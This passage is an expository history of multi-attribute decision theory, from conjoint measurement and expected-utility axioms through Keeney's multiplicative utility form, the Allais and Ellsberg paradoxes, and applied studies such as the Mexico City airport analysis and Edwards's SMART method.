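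if (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q), then (a, r) ~ (c, p)

The Thomsen condition is enough here because solvability ensures that many pairs of options are equally good. In the table of nine flats, no two flats are equally good, so the condition never applies and could not have shown that no sum represents those preferences.

### Why a third attribute removes the problem

With three or more attributes, the extra condition follows from preferential independence, as the example of the flats shows. Suppose that going from 30 m² to 50 m² is also worth one step, the same as $100 of rent or the first 12 minutes of commute. Flat P costs $1,300 with a 48-minute commute, and flat Q costs $1,400 with a 33-minute commute. Both are 30 m². The analyst changes each flat twice, each time swapping one step on one attribute for one step on another.

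| | Flat P | Flat Q |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,300, 48 minutes, 30 m² | $1,400, 33 minutes, 30 m² |
| After one swap | $1,300, 60 minutes, 50 m² | $1,500, 33 minutes, 50 m² |
| After two swaps | $1,400, 48 minutes, 50 m² | $1,400, 48 minutes, 50 m² |

The person has already accepted each of these swaps with the remaining attribute at some other level. For example, the earlier answers show that a 48-minute commute with 30 m² is as good as a 60-minute commute with 50 m² when the rent is $1,500. By preferential independence, the two are also equally good when the rent is $1,300. The other three swaps work the same way. Together the swaps turn P and Q into the same flat, so by transitivity P and Q must be equally good. The scales therefore pass the check without any cancellation axiom.

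The argument relies on every pair of attributes being independent of the third. In Von Winterfeldt and Fischer's farm example, preferences were consistent on each attribute taken singly, but that is not enough. If a person's trade-off between home and drive changes with the transit line, a swap they accept with one transit line may not be acceptable with another.

The 1971 theorem assumes that restricted solvability holds for every attribute. If at least three attributes make some difference to the person, a sum represents the preferences if and only if they are complete, transitive and preferentially independent and meet the Archimedean condition. If only two attributes make a difference, the preferences must also meet the Thomsen condition.

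Debreu reached a similar result by assuming continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in an option never cause abrupt changes in preference. Krantz and his co-authors showed that their solvability and Archimedean conditions hold wherever Debreu's assumptions do, and in some cases where Debreu's assumptions fail. But they had not proved that their scales were continuous, as Debreu had for his. Wakker supplied the missing proof in 1988 and concluded that the algebraic approach of 1971 is more general.

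### How far the scales are fixed

Two analysts who measure the same person may start from different rents and use different rods. Their scales f and g will then differ, but only in a limited way:

gᵢ(xᵢ) = αfᵢ(xᵢ) + βᵢ, with the same positive α for every attribute

Each attribute's scale can have its own zero, just as calendars can count from different years, but all the scales must share the same unit. An analyst who doubles the scale for rent must also double the scales for commute and size, or the trade-offs will be wrong.

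Counting steps gives the person's weights. The range of rents covers five steps and the range of commutes three. If the range of sizes covers two, their shares of the ten steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights used for the three flats at the start. A weight is therefore a rate of exchange for a particular range, which is why the weight of rent had to grow when the $2,000 flat added more steps to the range. The analyst never asks how important rent is. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and critical mistake to set the weights by asking whether one attribute is more important than another, a question that has no meaning in this model.

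The scales are this precise only when the attributes have enough levels. With only a few levels, quite different scales can fit the same ranking. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, one attribute has three levels and the other has two, and a sum fits the ranking of all six combinations. With their other scores held fixed, the middle level's score can lie anywhere from one-sixth to five-sixths of the way between the scores of the worst and best levels. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when a finite set of comparisons does determine the scales. An analyst who knows only how someone ranks a handful of flats should therefore not expect to learn that person's weights exactly.

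The scales are also unique only among sums. A product can represent the same ranking, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The accuracy and explosive yield of MacCrimmon's missiles, for example, were valuable mainly in combination. Suppose a missile's worth is its accuracy score times its yield score. A missile with scores of 2 and 8 is then worth 16, as is one with scores of 4 and 4. In logarithms to base 2, the totals are 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, which are also equal. Rescaling separately valued attributes can therefore help, at least for interactions of this kind, and MacCrimmon was too pessimistic in thinking that it never could. This method fails if a score can be zero, since yield makes no difference to a missile that never hits. It also fails for lotteries, which need a separate theory, because taking logarithms can change which gamble has the higher expected value.

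### What a test can settle

Before these theorems, the claim that someone's preferences add up was hard to refute, because if one set of weights did not fit, another might. The theorems let an experimenter refute the claim for a given set of attributes without estimating any weights, by finding a clear violation of preferential independence or double cancellation. Wakker reports that Adams and Fagot tested a variant of the Thomsen condition in 1959, before either theorem appeared in print, and that Coombs, Bezembinder and Goode tested a related condition, triple cancellation, in 1967.

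The empirical content of the solvability and continuity assumptions is harder to determine. Continuity alone has no observable consequences, since nobody can observe infinitely small changes. But Wakker constructs an example in which observations are compatible with each condition separately but not with all of them together. So an assumption that looks like a mathematical convenience can restrict which preferences the theory allows, and it is usually unclear by how much.

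Von Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that tests can eliminate an additive model but never verify it, because the conditions usually cover infinitely many options. They also saw a difficulty specific to decision aiding. A rigorous test would require people to rank complicated options consistently, but they seek an analyst's help because they cannot do that. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer proposed testing the conditions on easy choices designed to reveal real violations. If those choices satisfy the conditions, the analyst uses them to build the scales, then extends the scales to the hard choices. This is sensible, but the extension rests on a judgement that the person's values work the same way in both kinds of choice, which no theorem establishes.

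Standard sequences are also hard to use in practice. The person must judge when two options are exactly equal, often options that do not exist, and each question builds on the previous answer. If the person says 45 minutes in the first round when 48 would have been right, every later step starts from the wrong value. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that decision analysts seldom use the procedure for real decisions and prefer simpler methods with less theory behind them.

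The theorems show that if preferences meet certain conditions, a sum represents them. They do not show that anyone's preferences meet those conditions, or that it is irrational to violate preferential independence. The diner who wants white wine with fish is not making a mistake, and in Von Winterfeldt and Fischer's example there was a good reason to care more about the drive when there was no transit line. They advised analysts to look for violations that a decision-maker intends and can justify, and to distinguish these from inconsistent answers and crude shortcuts.

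The person who ranked the nine flats could be either kind of case. An analyst can go through the two trade-offs that lead to the contradiction and ask whether the person wants to change any of the rankings. If not, the analyst can still use a more general model, in which a flat's value is some increasing function of separate scores for size and commute. That model requires independence only for single attributes, and the rankings of the nine flats meet this condition. The person can still reject any flat that another one dominates. But the model allows almost any increasing function, so the analyst cannot work out from a few trade-offs how the person would rank the remaining flats.

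## 1965 to 1976: extending the theory to uncertain outcomes

The theorems of the 1960s apply when a person knows what each option will bring, but a job seeker often doesn't. In an example from von Winterfeldt and Fischer, someone can accept a job with a fair salary right away, or refuse it and wait to hear about a better-paid job they have applied for. Decision theorists treat waiting as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

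A value function cannot settle this choice. Suppose the person scores having no job at 0, the fair job at 40 and the better job at 100, and waiting gives an even chance of the better job or no job. Waiting then has an expected score of 50, which is higher than the fair job's 40. But scores of 0, 63 and 100 rank the outcomes in the same order and favor the fair job. Preferences among outcomes that are sure to happen cannot show which scores to use. Additive scales built from trade-offs are more precise but have the same limitation, because how much salary a person would give up for a shorter commute does not show how much risk they are willing to take.

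### Numbers that rank lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how to find numbers that do rank lotteries. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, sets out a version with three axioms, which Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1952. Let p, q and r be lotteries, and let αp + (1 − α)r be the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, as before. They must also be continuous:

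if p ≻ q ≻ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α between 0 and 1

And they must satisfy the independence axiom, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1:

p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r

Suppose a person prefers p to q, and a coin toss will decide whether they get r instead. The independence axiom requires them still to prefer p to q as the outcome if they don't get r. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this axiom without stating it, and Fishburn and Wakker (1995) report that the omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

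If preferences meet the three axioms, there is a utility function u such that

p ≿ q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome xᵢ. The person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary. To measure u, an analyst can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then ask the job seeker what chance of the better job, with no job otherwise, would be exactly as good as the fair job for certain. If the answer is 0.7, the fair job has a utility of 0.7, and the person should not give it up for an even chance.

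The theory also assumes that only the final probabilities matter. A coin toss that gives the winner a 50% chance of a prize must be as good as a 25% chance of the same prize. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries and notes that the early followers of von Neumann and Morgenstern all accepted it. Most of them built it into the mathematics, where it was easy to overlook.

### When utility is a sum

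None of this requires u to be a sum over attributes. Yet many procedures for rating people and products depend on additivity, often implicitly, as Fishburn (1965) observed in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He gave a condition for additivity in terms of lotteries.

Suppose a job seeker has two offers, and each firm will decide by a coin toss which post the new recruit gets.

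| Offer | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | $60,000, six weeks' leave | $40,000, two weeks' leave |
| Split | $60,000, two weeks' leave | $40,000, six weeks' leave |

One job offer gives an even chance of a high salary with long leave or a low salary with short leave. Another gives an even chance of a high salary with short leave or a low salary with long leave. Both offers give the same chance of a high salary and the same chance of long leave, and they differ only in whether the two occur together. Utility is additive exactly when a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that, like these, have the same probabilities for the levels of each attribute considered separately.

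The proof for two attributes takes one line. Let x⁰ and y⁰ be the worst levels, and set the utility of having both at 0. Indifference between an even chance of (x, y) or (x⁰, y⁰) and an even chance of (x, y⁰) or (x⁰, y) means that

u(x, y) = u(x, y⁰) + u(x⁰, y)

The right-hand side has one term for each attribute, so u is a sum. Conversely, if u is a sum, its expected value depends only on each attribute's own probabilities, so the person must be indifferent.

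Fishburn's result places no restrictions on the attributes. Conjoint measurement needed attributes whose levels varied in fine steps, so that an improvement on one could exactly balance an improvement on another. In Fishburn's result the probabilities can be varied finely instead, so an attribute can have only two levels, such as having a garden or not.

The condition is easy to explain to a client, but many clients would reject it. Someone who wants to travel needs both money and time, and would probably prefer the all-or-nothing offer. Someone who dreads ending up with a bad salary and hardly any leave would prefer the split offer. An additive utility function cannot represent either preference. It gives the two offers the same expected utility whatever the weights are, because that figure depends only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, and not on which outcomes occur together.

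### Utility independence

Ralph Keeney looked for a weaker condition that would allow such preferences and still let an analyst study one attribute at a time. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among lotteries over it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney 1975) surveys the results that follow from this condition.

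To check the condition for salary, the analyst fixes leave at two weeks and asks what guaranteed salary would be as good as an even chance of $40,000 or $60,000. Suppose the person says $48,000. The analyst then fixes leave at six weeks and asks again. If the answer is still $48,000, and the answers for other salary lotteries also stay the same, salary is utility independent of leave. The condition could fail for someone who dreams of a month-long trip that requires a salary of $55,000. With six weeks' leave, this person may well gamble on the higher salary, but with two weeks' leave the trip is impossible and they may prefer the guaranteed salary.

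In symbols, attribute Y is utility independent of attribute X if

u(x, y) = f(x)g(y) + a(x), with f(x) always positive

as *Finite-Degree Utility Independence* (1982) puts it. For any fixed x, this is the function g multiplied by a positive number and shifted up or down. Neither change affects which lottery over Y has the higher expected utility.

If salary and leave are each utility independent of the other, very little remains to be measured. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utility functions for salary and leave, each running from 0 to 1. Let k₁ be the utility of the best salary with the worst leave, and k₂ the utility of the best leave with the worst salary. With the worst salary, utility rises from 0 to k₂ as leave improves, so it equals k₂u₂. With the best salary it rises from k₁ to 1, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. Any other salary lies a fraction u₁ of the way between these two lines, which gives

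u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The last term represents the interaction. It vanishes when k₁ and k₂ sum to one, and utility is then additive.

### The multiplicative form

With three or more attributes, Keeney's theorem combines utility independence with the preferential independence of the earlier theorems. It is enough to find one attribute that is utility independent of all the others and that forms, with each other attribute in turn, a pair preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function is then either the sum of the terms kᵢuᵢ or has the multiplicative form

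1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) ... (1 + kkₙuₙ)

The constant k is not a further judgement for the person to make. When every attribute is at its best, u and all the uᵢ equal 1, so k must satisfy

1 + k = (1 + kk₁)(1 + kk₂) ... (1 + kkₙ)

with k greater than −1 and not zero. If the kᵢ sum to less than one, k is positive, and if they sum to more than one, k is between −1 and 0. The additive model is the limiting case as k approaches zero, as Wendt (1973) notes in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*.

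Take the job seeker who wants to travel. The analyst asks what chance of the best job, with the worst job otherwise, would be as good as $60,000 with two weeks' leave for certain. The answer is 0.4, so k₁ is 0.4. The same question about $40,000 with six weeks' leave gives a k₂ of 0.3. Then

1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.3k) = 1 + 0.7k + 0.12k²

so 0.3k = 0.12k² and k = 2.5. Substituting this into the multiplicative form gives

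u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂

The all-or-nothing offer gives an even chance of 1 or 0, for an expected utility of 0.5. The split offer gives an even chance of 0.4 or 0.3, for an expected utility of 0.35. An additive utility function would rate the two offers equally.

Rescaling 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.57 and 0.43, so that they sum to one, is a harmless convention in a weighted sum, but here it would erase the interaction. The shortfall of 0.3 is the extra value of having good salary and good leave together. For someone who needs only one good thing about a job, k₁ and k₂ might be 0.8 and 0.6. Then k is about −0.83, the interaction term is −0.4u₁u₂, and the split offer is worth 0.7 against 0.5.

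The traveller's preferences also show why a value function is not enough. In this case

1 + 2.5u = (1 + u₁)(1 + 0.75u₂)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An additive value function therefore ranks every certain combination of salary and leave correctly for this person. But the expected value of that sum is the same for both offers, although the person clearly prefers one of them. Preferences can be additive for certain outcomes and not for lotteries.

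The multiplicative form needs one utility function and one constant for each attribute, the same information as the additive form. A person can check its conditions by considering only lotteries in which one attribute varies and trade-offs between two attributes. Keeney also mentioned a more general multilinear form, which needs a constant for every combination of best and worst levels, or eight constants for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. He considered the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more attributes, and thought they could be good approximations even when their conditions did not hold exactly.

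The multiplicative form is economical but restrictive, because the single constant k governs every interaction. The term for any two attributes i and j is kkᵢkⱼuᵢuⱼ, so either all pairs are worth more together than apart or all are worth less. The form therefore cannot represent a job seeker for whom leave makes money more useful but a company car makes it less necessary. It also cannot represent the farm example, in which a transit line changed the trade-off between home and drive, because it too requires pairs of attributes to be preferentially independent.

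The range matters as well. The traveller's utility equals 0.4u₁ + (0.3 + 0.3u₁)u₂. If the analyst extends the salary scale so far below $40,000 that u₁ drops under −1, the bracket becomes negative and extra leave counts against a job. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, proved more generally that if utility has no upper or lower limit, then either it is additive or preferences over some attributes reverse. An analyst who uses the multiplicative form should therefore keep to the range over which the person answered the questions.

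### Advice for people who find a choice hard

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, discussed preferences over several attributes under uncertainty in a 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Keeney's theorems followed, and in 1976 the two published a textbook that combined the theory with methods for questioning a decision-maker. They intended it to help people decide, and did not claim that people choosing without help multiply or even add utilities.

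In his 1975 survey, Keeney argued that a person might want help with a decision because tradeoffs and uncertainty are very difficult to handle logically and consistently in one's head. Once dominated options are gone, doing better on one objective usually means doing worse on another, and nobody can predict the consequences with certainty. Decision analysis divides the work into four steps: structure the problem, put probabilities on the consequences, measure the decision-maker's preferences, and calculate expected utilities. The analyst then varies the probabilities and constants to see whether the best option changes. Keeney called the measurement of preferences the weakest link, since analysts had models for estimating probabilities but usually left the decision-maker to combine the results with preferences informally.

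The theory offers advice, so Simon's objection that people have no weights does little to undermine it. But the advice is good only if maximising expected utility is a sensible aim, which some critics denied.

Wendt objected that nobody should maximise an expected value unless they are infinitely rich, because one large loss can put a person out of business. A utility function can give bankruptcy a very low value, but Wendt argued that the value would have to be infinitely low, which would violate the continuity axiom. This seems too strong. If bankruptcy has a utility of −1,000, the present position 0 and a good profit 1, a person with these utilities will refuse any gamble between profit and bankruptcy in which the chance of bankruptcy exceeds about one in a thousand. Only someone who would refuse every gamble with any chance of ruin needs an infinitely negative utility, and hardly anyone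 who runs a business is that cautious.

### Allais and Ellsberg

The French economist Maurice Allais raised a more troubling objection at a conference in Paris in May 1952. He described two choices between lotteries. The table below shows the prize for each ticket in millions of francs. Each of the 100 tickets is equally likely to be drawn.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
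|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, 11% chance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, 10% chance | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500), and the second implies the reverse. The independence axiom rules out this pattern because, within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so their prize should make no difference.

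Mongin shows that Allais meant this as an argument about rational people. Allais held that a prudent person who understands probability may reasonably give special weight to certainty, though later writers mostly treated his argument as evidence about behaviour. When Allais first put the choices to Savage, Savage chose as Allais expected. He then considered the problem ticket by ticket, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his mind.

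In 1961, Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* raised an objection about unknown probabilities. In one of its examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second that they think it is less likely. No probabilities fit both preferences, so there is no expected utility to calculate. These people dislike ambiguity, which here means not knowing how many of the 60 balls are black.

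Ellsberg reported that several reasonable people persisted in these choices after thinking them over in the light of the axioms, some with regret. Savage was among them, "when last tested". Debreu and the economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while Raiffa tended to violate them, felt guilty about it and went back to analyse the problem. These reports show that a person can understand the axioms and still not want to follow them, but they cover only a circle of theorists and do not show how common the attitude is.

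### Asking people to reconsider

Mongin's review covers five experiments on Allais's problem between 1968 and 1979, in which 27% to 61% of people violated expected utility. An adviser needs to know whether people want to correct such choices once they see the conflict, and some of the experimenters tried to find out.

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, examined axioms essentially the same as Savage's. According to Mongin, he gave business executives a variant of Allais's problem, then showed them two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One answer followed the axiom and defended it, while the other made Allais's choices and appealed to certainty. The executives said which they preferred and why. After two more rounds, MacCrimmon interviewed them, and during the interviews they moved towards the axiom.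 This supports Savage, but an interviewer who tries to clear up misunderstandings can easily end up persuading people.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an experiment without the interview. Their participants chose, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. In the second round 17 of 29 chose as Allais had predicted, so violations of expected utility persisted even after participants had considered the opposing argument. In a second experiment, new participants rated the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly followed expected utility. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results, and Mongin regrets that they did not run further experiments to explain them.

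The later evidence is also divided. When experimenters repeated the 1974 design with 147 people and real money, 60 violated the axiom at first and 61 did so after each person had read the argument against their own choice. Of the 60 original violators, 32 switched to following the axiom, but 33 people who had followed it now violated it, nearly all in Allais's direction. In 2022 the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported a different test, in which people first said which general principles they wanted their choices to follow. Most picked the principle behind the independence axiom and then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% of these people changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle.

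An adviser cannot assume from these results that clients will accept the axiom once they understand it. But many people do revise their choices when someone explains the conflict, so not every violation reflects a considered view. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer's advice to separate intended violations from mistakes applies here too, and an adviser can do this only by asking the client.

### What the objections touch

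The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes do not affect the theorems of Debreu and of Luce and Tukey, because those theorems do not involve lotteries. Someone who insists on the choices in Allais's example can still have an additive value function for flats.

The forms of Fishburn and Keeney are more vulnerable because they break up a function whose expected value is supposed to rank lotteries. Their theorems remain valid, but if a person's considered preferences violate independence, no such function exists. It matters little which axiom is to blame. Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, points out that researchers had found Allais's pattern only when they described each lottery in a single stage. The few experiments that kept two stages visible supported the rule that replacing a prize with a better one improves a lottery. On this view, people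 fail to see that the one-stage and two-stage descriptions are equivalent. That would make their choices easier to excuse, but the multi-attribute forms also depend on this equivalence.

Even a client who accepts all the axioms may give distorted answers. The questions that produced k₁ and k₂ compare a certain outcome with a lottery, and Allais's example suggests that people give extra weight to certainty. Suppose the constants that reflect the client's considered preferences are 0.6 and 0.4, so that utility is additive. If the extra weight on certainty raises the answers to 0.7 and 0.5, they sum to 1.2, and the analyst will conclude that salary and leave are partial substitutes, although they do not interact.

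Fishburn's comparison of the two job offers involves no sure outcome, but it has a similar weakness. Luce describes rank-dependent theories, in which the weight on an outcome depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in the lottery. Suppose a person has an additive utility function with constants of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives the worse outcome of an even chance a weight of 0.6. This person values the all-or-nothing offer at 0.4 and the split offer at 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. They prefer the split offer out of caution, even though salary and leave do not interact. Fishburn's condition is therefore a reliable test of additive utility only for people who weight outcomes by their probabilities.

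Ellsberg wanted to keep the axioms, but thought people could use them to better effect by not applying them where information is scanty or conflicting. This exception hardly matters for a choice between job offers that depend on a coin toss, but it may cover the most important attribute of a power station when experts disagree about its accident risk.

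## 1965 to 1977: the theory in practice, and disputes over measuring weights

A computer could make a person's choices if it had the value that person placed on every possible situation, but nobody can supply all those values. *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations* (Yntema and Klem, 1965) tested whether a computer could work out most of them from a few judgements. Keeney reports that twenty US Air Force pilots, all experienced at landing in varied conditions, judged how safe it would be to land in situations that differed on three attributes. The cloud ceiling ranged from 100 to 5,000 feet, visibility from a quarter of a mile to five miles, and the fuel left at touchdown from 15 to 250 gallons. Wind, other traffic and all other conditions stayed at a standard level.

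Yntema and Klem called their method "interpolation between corners". It uses the multilinear form, with the eight combinations of best and worst levels as the corners of a cube. The pilot supplies a value for each corner and a curve for each attribute, and the computer calculates the values of all other situations. Suppose that, with plenty of fuel, a pilot scores the worst ceiling and visibility at 0, a high ceiling alone at 20, good visibility alone at 30, and the two together at 100. A situation halfway up both value scales scores the average of the four corners, 37.5. An additive model would have to score the two together at 50, so it could not represent a pilot who thinks a high ceiling is of little use in fog.

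Each pilot then chose between the two situations in each of 40 pairs. Yntema and Klem compared these choices with the ones the pilot's own function implied, and judged the results satisfactory. Agreement with the pilot was the right test because they wanted a machine to choose as the pilot would. It does not show that the pilots were right about safety, which would require accident records.

### An airport for Mexico City

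In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) reports the study Keeney did for the ministry with Raiffa and the engineer Richard de Neufville. Their model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights among the area's airports on six attributes: cost, capacity, access time, safety, social disruption and noise. The analysts estimated probabilities for the effects on all six and measured a utility function for the country's director of airports.

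*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reproduces one of the questions this required. Under one option, an airport exposes 1.5 million people to high noise levels and kills or seriously injures one person a year. Under the other, it exposes only 2,500 people to the noise but kills or seriously injures more. How many casualties under the second option would make the two equally good? An answer of 11 would mean that sparing about 1.5 million people the noise is worth ten more casualties a year. To check preferential independence, the analyst has to ask again with the other attributes at different levels, and then do the same for other pairs of attributes, of which there are 15 if there are six attributes.

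A second model covered less tangible matters such as political effects, prestige and flexibility to change course. Keeney says the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its influence on the final decision was unclear.

According to Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote a thesis on airport planning in Toronto, the ministry had wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. Raiffa advised upgrading the old airport before making such a large and irrevocable commitment. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and in 2001 the government gave up the claim. Meanwhile, the old airport's capacity grew to nearly 40 million passengers a year. According to Mexico News Daily's *Aviation analysis firm says original airport would have been better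 bet*, a later replacement at Texcoco was partly built before an incoming president cancelled it in 2018.

Borins credits Raiffa with foresight, and the advice looks good in hindsight. But a cautious adviser might have given the same advice without measuring anyone's preferences, so we can learn little from the outcome about whether the utility function helped.

### Weights from lotteries

The lottery questions that measured the job seeker's constants become laborious when there are many attributes. Slovic and colleagues give the example of apartments that differ on 14 attributes. To find each of the 14 weights, someone choosing among them has to compare a gamble between the best and worst possible apartments with a sure apartment that has the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other 13.

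The analyst needs further questions to trace how utility rises between the worst and best levels, because each answer gives only one point on one curve. The analyst can either ask for a probability again or fix the gamble at even odds and ask which guaranteed level would be equally desirable.

These questions specify the best and worst levels of every attribute, so the range is part of what the person judges. If the highest rent among the three flats rises from $1,500 to $2,000, the worst flat in the gamble changes and the person faces a new question. But the questions also introduce risk, which the actual choice may not involve.

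An analyst can avoid lotteries by asking people which combinations of two attributes they consider equally good, but this becomes very tedious with many attributes. Slovic and colleagues found that research comparing the methods supported no clear conclusions. They recommended a study by Vertinsky and Wong as a model for future work. In that study, people gave more reliable answers to questions about even-odds gambles than to questions about equally good combinations, and found the gambles easier. However, their answers about combinations predicted more of their later choices, so it is unclear which method came closer to what they wanted.

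Keeney suspected that a willingness to think hard mattered more than mathematical training. He had measured a utility function for the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have in stock and the percentage of stocked blood that went out of date. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, yet Keeney felt that the procedure went very smoothly. She could answer the questions, which is encouraging, but she had to consider only two attributes, both of which she dealt with at work.

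### Edwards's shortcut

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, wanted to stop asking people about imaginary options. Edwards (1976), in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*, says that in his experience the answers are unreliable and do not represent real preferences. The questions also bore people so much that they either reject the process or give whatever answers the sequence of questions seems to suggest. Edwards called his alternative the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, or SMART.

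The analyst begins by establishing whose values count, what the decision is, which options are available and which attributes matter. The person ranks the attributes by importance, gives the least important one 10 points, and works upwards, giving each of the others points in proportion to its importance. Someone choosing a flat might give size 10 points, commute 15 and rent 25. The analyst checks each implied ratio, for example by asking whether rent is two and a half times as important as size, and the person can revise earlier answers. Dividing each number by the total of 50 gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The analyst then scores each option on each attribute, often by drawing a straight line between the attribute's lowest and highest plausible levels, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight, and adds the results.

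Edwards thought eight attributes were plenty and 15 too many, because minor ones end up with trivial weights. He told analysts to leave out less important goals rather than aim for a complete list. Slovic and colleagues warned that omitting an important attribute could seriously alter the results. But they also cited a study of apartments in which two attribute lists that only partly overlapped gave reasonably similar preferences.

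It is unclear what people mean when they say that rent is two and a half times as important as size. Edwards wanted equal differences in weighted score to stand for equal changes in desirability, but acknowledged that people usually need careful instruction to understand this. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt instructed their students to take ranges into account, and most still failed to. Scoring over a plausible range, instead of the range among the options, helps a little, because adding a flat at $2,000 leaves the scale unchanged if the person already considered that rent plausible. But the person still has to judge the importance of rent with the whole range from $1,000 to $2,000 in mind.

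### How close to one is close enough?

Slovic and colleagues wrote that the theory justifies the lottery questions, which are exceedingly complex, but not direct ratings, which are easy to give. Even if people have underlying weights, nobody had shown which method recovers them with less error.

The same problem arises when the analyst has to decide whether utility is additive. It is additive only if the weights from the lottery questions sum to one, and weights based on real answers rarely sum to exactly one. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that there was no theory of error for judging whether a sum of 1.4, for example, was close enough.

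Whether a total well above one is evidence against an additive function depends on what kind of errors people make when stating weights. Suppose that someone's true weights on 14 attributes sum to one, and that each stated weight is typically off by 0.03. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, the sum is typically off by about 0.11, and a total of 1.4 is strong evidence against an additive function. But if the person overvalues certainty and so overstates every weight by 0.03, the total is 1.42 even though utility is additive, so the total alone cannot distinguish these cases.

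The other tests are no easier. To show how demanding they are, Slovic and colleagues recommended reading 54 pages of dialogue in which Keeney questions an expert about ways of generating electricity. Analysts often skipped the tests. The three psychologists thought this could be reasonable rather than lazy, since an analyst might suspect that an unjustified model would cause fewer errors than one chosen from confused answers.

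Analysts can at least calculate how large an error in a weight would change the choice. In the example of the three flats, flat A comes first when rent has a weight of 0.5. If the weight of rent falls while commute and size keep their ratio of 3 to 2, A stays ahead until the weight reaches about 0.44, where all three flats tie. Below that, C comes first. A person who is confident that the weight is at least 0.45 can take A, but the calculation doesn't help someone who is unsure whether it is 0.4 or 0.5.

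### What would show that the aid works?

Many early studies compared a model's results with the same people's unaided judgements of the same options. The two usually agreed well, and researchers took this as evidence that the model was valid. Slovic and colleagues objected that if unaided judgement is good enough to serve as the standard, nobody needs the model. And if people are as bad at complex unaided decisions as a decade of research suggested, close agreement might count against the model. This objection applies to anyone who claims to improve on judgement, but not to Yntema and Klem, who set out to reproduce the pilots' judgement.

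Some researchers looked for agreement among methods instead. In a study by Gregory Fischer, three procedures that broke the options down into attributes agreed with one another better than three ways of judging the options as a whole did. This shows that the breakdown makes answers more consistent, but the answers could still be wrong, because procedures that share a bias will also agree.

Slovic and colleagues report that most practitioners and theorists relied on the axioms. On this view, a person who accepts the axioms, and whose preferences pass the tests for a particular model, can be sure of doing the right thing, and no further question of validity remains. The argument has some force, because someone who wants their choices to be transitive has a reason to correct choices that run in a circle, even if those choices seem intuitively right.

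But the argument holds only if the numbers are right. A person can accept every axiom and still give the wrong answer about noise and casualties, and the calculation will then consistently apply a trade-off they do not believe in. Some people also reject the independence axiom after considering it. Slovic and colleagues add that transcripts suggest clients are under considerable pressure to adopt the analyst's perspective, so a client's satisfaction is weak evidence that the analysis met their needs. SMART users who skip the tests cannot rely on the argument from the axioms at all. Edwards instead defended SMART on the grounds that a weighted average comes very close to more complicated utility functions.

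### Conservationists and developers

Edwards and his student Peter Gardiner tried the method on a public dispute. In 1972 California's voters had placed development along the coast under a state commission and six regional ones. Fourteen people involved in coastal planning took part, including two commissioners for the Los Angeles area, several active conservationists and one major developer. They rated 15 invented but realistic applications to build housing in Venice, a district of Los Angeles. Each application gave eight facts, such as distance from the sea, number of dwellings per acre, height, rent and parking.

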